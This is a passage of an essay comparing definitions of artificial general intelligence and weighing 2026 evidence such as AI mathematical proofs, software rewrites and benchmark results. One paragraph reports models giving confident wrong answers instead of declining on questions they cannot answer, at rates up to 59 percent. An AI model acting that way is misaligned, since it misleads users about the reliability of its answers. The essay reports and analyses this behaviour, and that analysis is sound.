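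People who favour the threshold definition don't need that argument. Yudkowsky agrees that no physically possible mind could solve every problem. He and Soares claim only that humans can learn far more domains than chimpanzees can, which would be true even if both species could handle only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues offer no evidence against the comparison with chimpanzees, and they describe human adaptability as incredible.

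Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this and reply that words matter when they name the goal of a field. They worry that developers who take humans as the model of generality will only try to imitate humans and will miss useful things that no human can do. They also think that with limited resources, a system built to fold both proteins and laundry will be worse at each than a specialized system. Even if they are right, this is a claim about how to build AI, and it doesn't show that the versatile system is less general.

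They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can learn to outdo humans at anything humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast the system learns new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but he thinks human abilities are the only sensible yardstick at present, while they want to include tasks beyond those abilities. They don't specify which tasks count as useful, or whether speed is measured in hours, attempts or dollars. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the choice of unit can matter.

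### Could a learning measure test for the threshold?

The threshold definition has no test for a single system, and learning measures come closest to providing one. A game with no words or instructions puts its player in something like a new domain. Such games also suit comparisons between species, because Chollet thinks other primates largely share the basic notions his tests assume. Researchers could in principle give simple games of this kind to chimpanzees, children and machines, and count how many actions each needed.

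Such a test would measure only part of what the threshold definition covers. A person learns one of these games in minutes but needs years to become an engineer, and spends much of that time using one skill to acquire the next. A system might be excellent at short games but bad at building on what it learned last month. To keep his formula simple, Chollet has the system start each task afresh, though he says the formula could be extended to learning over a lifetime.

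A test of novelty also becomes less useful once people know what its tasks are like, because developers can prepare for them even without seeing the actual questions. Chollet therefore wants the tasks to be new to the developers as well as to the system. ARC Prize has replaced its test twice, and Faisal reports that a fourth version, about inventing new ideas, is due in early 2027. Scores from different versions can't be compared directly, so there is no fixed scale on which to mark a permanent threshold.

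Even a perfect scale would not show where general intelligence begins. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) concludes that general intelligence is a matter of degree under Chollet's definition, and Chollet says the same. A machine that needed 500 trials to learn to pick out the odd wooden block would fall between chimpanzees and six-year-olds, but the trial counts would not determine which group it belongs with.

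The right cut-off depends on its purpose. ARC Prize asks for learning as efficient as a human's, which makes sense as a goal for engineers. But if that means matching the median human player, many people would fail, even though they have general intelligence in the threshold sense. A cut-off meant to separate humans from chimpanzees would have to be low enough to include slow human learners, so a machine could pass while learning much less efficiently than most people.

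## What each definition says about the AI systems of 2026

People need an exact threshold for general intelligence only in doubtful cases, and some researchers think the best AI systems are no longer doubtful. In a February 2026 Nature commentary, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that AI already has general intelligence. They write that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*), but they think people can recognise clear cases without one. For example, humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator does not, even though it multiplies faster than anyone.

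### The case that AI is already there

Chen and colleagues start from a performance definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. It should perform strongly in many domains. They don't require perfection or mastery of every field, because no person has either.

Chen and colleagues use three tiers of evidence, according to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In an experiment reported in 2025, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human in 73 percent of text conversations, more often than they did the real humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues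 held in February that leading models met the first two tiers. They don't require the third, which few people would meet.

Their argument depends on judging machines as people judge one another, by conversation and problem solving. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects, in a comment on Daily Nous, that people also know where human answers come from. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but a glance is much weaker evidence if someone has been making convincing imitations. Maudlin is right that the same answer can be better evidence about a person than about a machine, and this is a good reason to test machines more widely. He also holds that no output, however good, could be enough evidence by itself.

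In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that we already know how language models work. They predict the next token (a word or part of one), and Vannacci thinks this explains their behaviour without supposing intelligence. By that reasoning, people would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists worked out how brains produce speech. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also does little to explain how it found a particular proof. Bergen says researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

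Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, offer evidence that similar answers can come from different ways of judging. In one study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdict. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even if the question mentioned the uncertainty. This is a serious problem for anyone who tests only easy cases, but less of a problem for performance definitions in general, because a test with enough uncertain cases would reveal the difference.

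Chen and colleagues also reject the main idea behind learning-based definitions. They answer the objection that models need far more examples than children do by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. The two do play equally well, but Chollet would say that the second is better at learning, and that this is what "intelligence" should mean. The example can't settle which definition to use, because it will persuade only people who already care about the finished skill.

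Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but they call it anthropocentric to demand that models have bodies. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, finds this inconsistent, since controlling a body is one of the things human minds do. Chen and colleagues also say that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Will Conner replies that a general mind plausibly has to form new goals when its situation changes. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the commentary, concludes that human-level intelligence is a tangle of abilities, so AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another.

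### Strengths and weaknesses in late 2026

Mathematics changed most after the commentary appeared. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025. The system slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short on 8. One of the mathematicians thought an expert could have matched any single result with a few months' work.

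On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results at once. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists about a dozen in or near computer science, and Aaronson thinks any of them could have been the result of the year in its area. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's model. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP.

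The day after that, OpenAI answered a question from the late 1960s about how quickly two grids of numbers can be multiplied. If each grid has *n* rows and *n* columns, the school method takes about *n*³ steps. OpenAI had already shown that the exponent could be reduced to 9/4, and now proved that it can't go lower. With the best method, doubling *n* therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 8. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson writes that he never expected a proof of this kind to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. These results meet the commentary's superhuman tier in mathematics, nine months after the commentary claimed that AI had met the first two tiers.

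AI systems also complete large software projects. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes moving a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines. One engineer, backed by a team, led most of the work and estimated that it would once have taken a team a year or two.

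Proofs and program rewrites can be checked reliably, unlike the results of many other tasks. A computer can verify each step of a formal proof, and programmers can compare a rewritten program with the original.

Models do much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*) and found that two newer models scored near chance and a third below it. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40 and 60 percent, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. The experts could also be wrong about some of the proposals. But there is no sign that getting better at mathematics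 has improved the models' judgement of research.

Some models also guess at questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 59 percent of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly. The firm's October figures, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, were 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates don't measure how many questions each model answers correctly. A model that answers 90 questions in 100 correctly and guesses wrong on 6 of the other 10 makes more mistakes than one that answers 50 correctly and guesses wrong on 2, but most people would still prefer the first. The range from 4 to 59 percent suggests that frequent guessing is a feature of particular models and not of language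 models in general.

Of current models' weaknesses, limited long-term learning is the hardest to measure. A language model's parameters normally stay the same while people use it, so anything it learns in a conversation lasts only if software saves a record and gives it to the model again later. Such records can be very effective, as they were for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. But nobody has published a test of current models that lasts as long as an engineer's training, which takes years.

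David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compares the models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who can't reliably form new memories. He doesn't think the condition removes general intelligence. The comparison suits performance definitions, since someone with amnesia may still reason well about whatever is in front of them. It is less helpful for the other definitions, which are about the ability to learn, because such a person has lost much of that ability.

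It can even be unclear what counts as the learner. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) asks whether these debates are about one model, one conversation or all the conversations together. If a thousand copies are running and one of them works out a company's filing system, the other 999 won't have that information unless somebody passes the record on. This question hardly arises for people, because each person has one body and one memory.

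### Do the proofs contain new ideas?

Ruthenis argued in 2023 that small scientific discoveries would be poor evidence of general intelligence. A language model has read far more than any scientist, so it may connect two known ideas that no specialist had put together, without forming a new concept. Ruthenis considered testing an AI by training it only on material from before a certain date and seeing what it discovered. Discoveries that people made a year or two later might require only a clever combination of known ideas, while those made eighty years later would be beyond most humans too.

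The AI results from early 2026 mostly fit this doubt. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the mathematician Terence Tao's view that AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős came mainly from searching and recombining existing techniques. Scientific American similarly reports that an AI proof about loops in networks got slightly more out of methods people had already tried.

OpenAI's result of May 2026 is harder to classify. It disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points on a flat surface, using tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. The Decoder quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar as saying that current models are capable of "original ingenious ideas", though another mathematician, Bloom, saw nothing fundamentally new in the geometry. Ruthenis expected a well-read machine to import tools from distant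 fields, but mathematicians regard this as a sign of great originality when a person does it.

Later results are harder to explain as combinations. After an AI made progress in August on an equation that governs the primes, James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the AI's work seemed to contain one. October's results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. In messages published by her husband, Aaronson, she says that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", different from both codes she would have recognised.

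In another case, an influential 1996 paper claimed that a certain mathematical object could not exist. According to Quanta Magazine, an AI-assisted proof that Alpöge publicised showed that it does, and mathematicians now think the 1996 paper was wrong. A system that only blended what it had read would have been biased toward the paper's conclusion.

A proof can also combine old and new ideas. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes the two VP ≠ VNP proofs as a highly non-trivial "compression" step followed by diagonalization, an old method that constructs something different from every item on a list. The same post reports a fast new algorithm for connecting all the points of a network using links with the lowest total weight. The three researchers who published it wrote that the main ideas came entirely from AI, and that their own work was to check and simplify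 them.

In mathematics, these results largely answer Ruthenis's doubt. If inventing a new code to prove a conjecture that specialists had failed to prove is only recombination, then so is most of the best human mathematics. The main uncertainty is that people have understood very few of the proofs. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines of code, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The proof may contain a new theory, or an enormous number of familiar steps. It is also weaker evidence of what AI can do alone than the network algorithm is, because Alpöge worked on it himself, although he wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

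De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that something nobody can understand is not a proof, because a proof should give people insight. They may be right about what mathematics is for, but this has little bearing on the system's ability, since finding a correct argument is just as hard whether or not anyone can follow it.

Intelligibility matters if general intelligence is the ability to take part in a culture, because that includes teaching. Moshkovitz found the AI-written Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. But OpenAI's model Astra was fairly useful for explaining it. When she asked about one part of the argument, Astra combined claims from all over the paper into reasonable statements.

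The proofs also don't show whether AI can form good new concepts in subjects where computers can't check the results, such as history and psychology. Ruthenis expected a general mind to build one new concept on another without constant outside correction, but proof checkers can supply that correction at every step.

### What the comparison with chimpanzees can show

Yudkowsky's argument from the range of human skills doesn't work for language models. Humans learned algebra and shipbuilding even though evolution never prepared them for either, whereas developers trained the models on a vast amount of writing about both. A model that answers questions in fifty fields may have learned each of them separately. New proofs and unfamiliar games are better evidence of general intelligence than exam results, because only what a model does beyond its training counts as human achievements do.

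In their ability to absorb culture, the models are clearly on the human side. Apes raised in human homes pick up a few symbols and gestures but little else of the culture around them, while language models have taken in enough human culture to extend it. But the models need far more words of text to do this than a child needs to hear in conversation. The baboons that learned to combine two rules also succeeded eventually, after thousands of trials, and nobody concluded that they learn as people do. The comparison with apes shows that the models can absorb a culture, but it doesn't account for how much text they need.

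Early humans had to create the culture that AI models start with, so the order of events also differs. In the section of If Anyone Builds It on thresholds, Yudkowsky and Soares note that AI systems had some knowledge of language and science from the start, and conclude that the steps that transformed human life, such as the beginning of language, may not be critical for AI. This weakens the chimpanzee comparison as a forecast, because whatever a model still lacks may be something that even early humans had.

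Yudkowsky and Soares thought in 2025 that AI had not yet got "all the way". Steven Byrnes agreed that year in *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay that also appeals to the small evolutionary distance between humans and chimpanzees. Byrnes thinks that human brains run a fairly simple learning algorithm that language models lack. His test is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human intervention. He says that humanity does such things without outside help, whereas AI needs people to assign its tasks and keep projects on course.

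Very few individuals could pass that test, so it is too strict for a definition that should include everyone who can learn new subjects. Byrnes gives a better example: remote-controlled robots. A person who has never used one can work out how to control it and improve rapidly within a few hours, with no research project to prepare them. A series of unfamiliar jobs of that size, each drawing on the last, would be a fairer test of the threshold definition than a mathematical proof or a billion-dollar company.

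Byrnes also used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that had stayed open for a very long time despite a large prize. He doubted that billions of dollars of investment would necessarily have produced a solution. AI helped to solve it the following year, but this doesn't refute his view of language models, which concerns long independent projects.

### The verdicts

The three definitions give at least five answers, because the performance and learning-based definitions each come in versions that disagree.

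| Definition | Evidence required | Verdict in late 2026 | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Learning new domains as humans do and chimpanzees don't | Partly met, by new mathematics and unfamiliar games | Whether the learning lasts and builds on itself |
| Performance, judged by breadth (Chen and colleagues) | Strong results in many fields | Met | Whether good answers on tests carry over to uncertain cases |
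| Performance, judged by completeness (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Full marks in all ten abilities | Not met by GPT-5, the latest model with a published score | How far newer models have closed the gaps |
| Learning-based, ignoring training | Learning new tasks from as little experience as people need | Met on short games | Whether this extends to open-ended work |
| Learning-based, counting training | The same, with all training data included | Not met | How to compare a model's training with what evolution gave people |

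The two performance-based definitions disagree about whether a system with a serious gap can qualify as AGI. Chen and colleagues would accept a system that is excellent at most things but remembers nothing from one day to the next. *A Definition of AGI* would reject it, however good it is at other things, such as proving theorems. Under the learning-based definitions, the result depends on the point from which one starts measuring learning.

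Better evidence could change some of these answers. Scoring the models of late 2026 on all ten abilities, for example, would bring the third row up to date within weeks. But evidence alone can't reconcile the last two rows, because they measure different things, and a model could pass one and fail the other indefinitely.

### Has AI crossed a threshold?

METR's time horizons suggest steady progress. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *If Anyone Builds It* but point out that progress can also look jumpy. AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol was a shock, though researchers could afterwards graph how Go programs had been improving. Similarly, the design behind language models was only modestly better on paper than its competitors, but AI became far more useful.

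Mathematics followed a similar pattern in 2026. Quanta Magazine calls the May result the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and the Riemann hypothesis was proved six months later. Just before Thanksgiving, Aaronson mentioned an AI-assisted theorem about quantum computing that would have been one of its field's top results in 2025. It had appeared only days earlier, yet he had to remind himself that it had happened. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) suggests that the Riemann proof may be mathematics' equivalent of Move 37, the AlphaGo move that no human expert had expected.

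Smooth improvement could have produced this jump, as in the earlier ten-step task. If a proof had 1,000 steps and errors were independent, raising a system's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 percent would increase its success rate from one attempt in 23,000 to more than one in three.

The timing of announcements also exaggerated the jump. Many of the papers that OpenAI released on 6 October are dated the last week of September, so the public saw in one day results that the company's researchers had seen come in over at least two weeks.

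If AI had crossed a single threshold of generality, many unrelated abilities should have improved together, as Yudkowsky thinks they did in human evolution. In 2026, AI improved sharply at mathematics, but its scores for judging research proposals stayed near chance. This pattern fits several separate thresholds better than one general one. Aaronson said the preceding week was much as he had imagined the beginning of a singularity, a runaway increase in AI ability, but he hopes that it will affect only hard mathematics.

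Size alone doesn't seem to mark the threshold. Human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a similar increase might be all AI needs. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, and one unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion, or 1,200 times as many. That is about six successive increases of the chimpanzee-to-human size. Models became much more capable along the way, but nobody has identified one of these increases as the point where they became general. One reason may be that parameters are a poor counterpart to neurons.

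Yudkowsky and Soares also list pieces that might still be missing. Limits in long-term memory and continuous learning may be holding AI back in a way that never affected humans, so that fixing them would make everything else "click". AI that builds better AI could start a feedback loop. The missing piece might also be a completely new design or something nobody has thought of.

Memory is the most plausible item on the list, because it is an obvious weakness and so much of what people do builds on what they learned last month. If lack of memory is what keeps these systems below the threshold, adding it should improve performance on many long tasks at once, including tasks the systems were not trained for. If scores rise only on memory tests, memory is one more ability among many. Researchers could check this when systems with such memory appear, whereas an unspecified threshold is harder to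 test.

The broader claim is difficult to test. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, that the threshold in primate brains would not have been obvious from outside. A smooth trend is therefore compatible with a threshold ahead, and a jump might be the threshold or one of several smaller ones. Their argument is a reason to be cautious about steady curves, but it doesn't show how to tell whether a particular system has crossed the threshold. Neither does Christiano's expectation of smooth growth, which allows for some fast changes along the way.

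### Minds that don't fit on one line

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that minds can't be ranked, though any claim that AI has reached or passed a human level assumes they can. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when the range of goals and environments is wider. There are a great many goals and environments and no natural way to count or weight them, so one reasonable scheme might give a system a score of 3.56, while an equally reasonable one might give it a very different score.

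Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines strengths and weaknesses in ways that people don't. A system can be superhuman at one task and fail at another that seems easier. Image classifiers, for instance, can mistake one object for a completely different one after a change to the picture that no human would notice. Critics have taken this to show that the classifiers understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments suggesting that they respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. People also make absurd mistakes about optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

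A single failure or success, however striking, therefore doesn't show whether a system has general intelligence. In the evidence from 2026, a model's poor score on research proposals doesn't undo its success with proofs, and that success helps little in predicting how it would run a small firm.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that apes presumably have general intelligence too, and ask why apes shouldn't be the standard, which is a difficult question for the threshold definition. A defender can answer that the definition was chosen to pick out something that needs explaining, and that only humans have produced anything like the human record of achievement. But the definition also raises the question of whether AI is on the chimpanzee or the human side of the gap. A system that learns an unfamiliar game in half as many moves as a person, but may not remember it the next day, is not clearly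 on either side.

If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, a performance definition has no single correct set of domains and weights, and a learning-based definition has no single correct unit of efficiency. They add that acquired knowledge and the ability to handle new problems are different kinds of capacity, with no natural way to weigh one against the other.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument still allows some comparisons. They accept, for example, that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. A mind that is at least as good as another at everything, and better at some things, also ranks higher however the abilities are weighted, as GPT-5 does against GPT-4. Humans come close to this against chimpanzees, with a few possible exceptions such as remembering briefly flashed numerals. People and the best AI systems of 2026 can't be ranked this way, because the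 systems prove theorems that no person could, while most people can still learn a new job over several months and remember how to do it.
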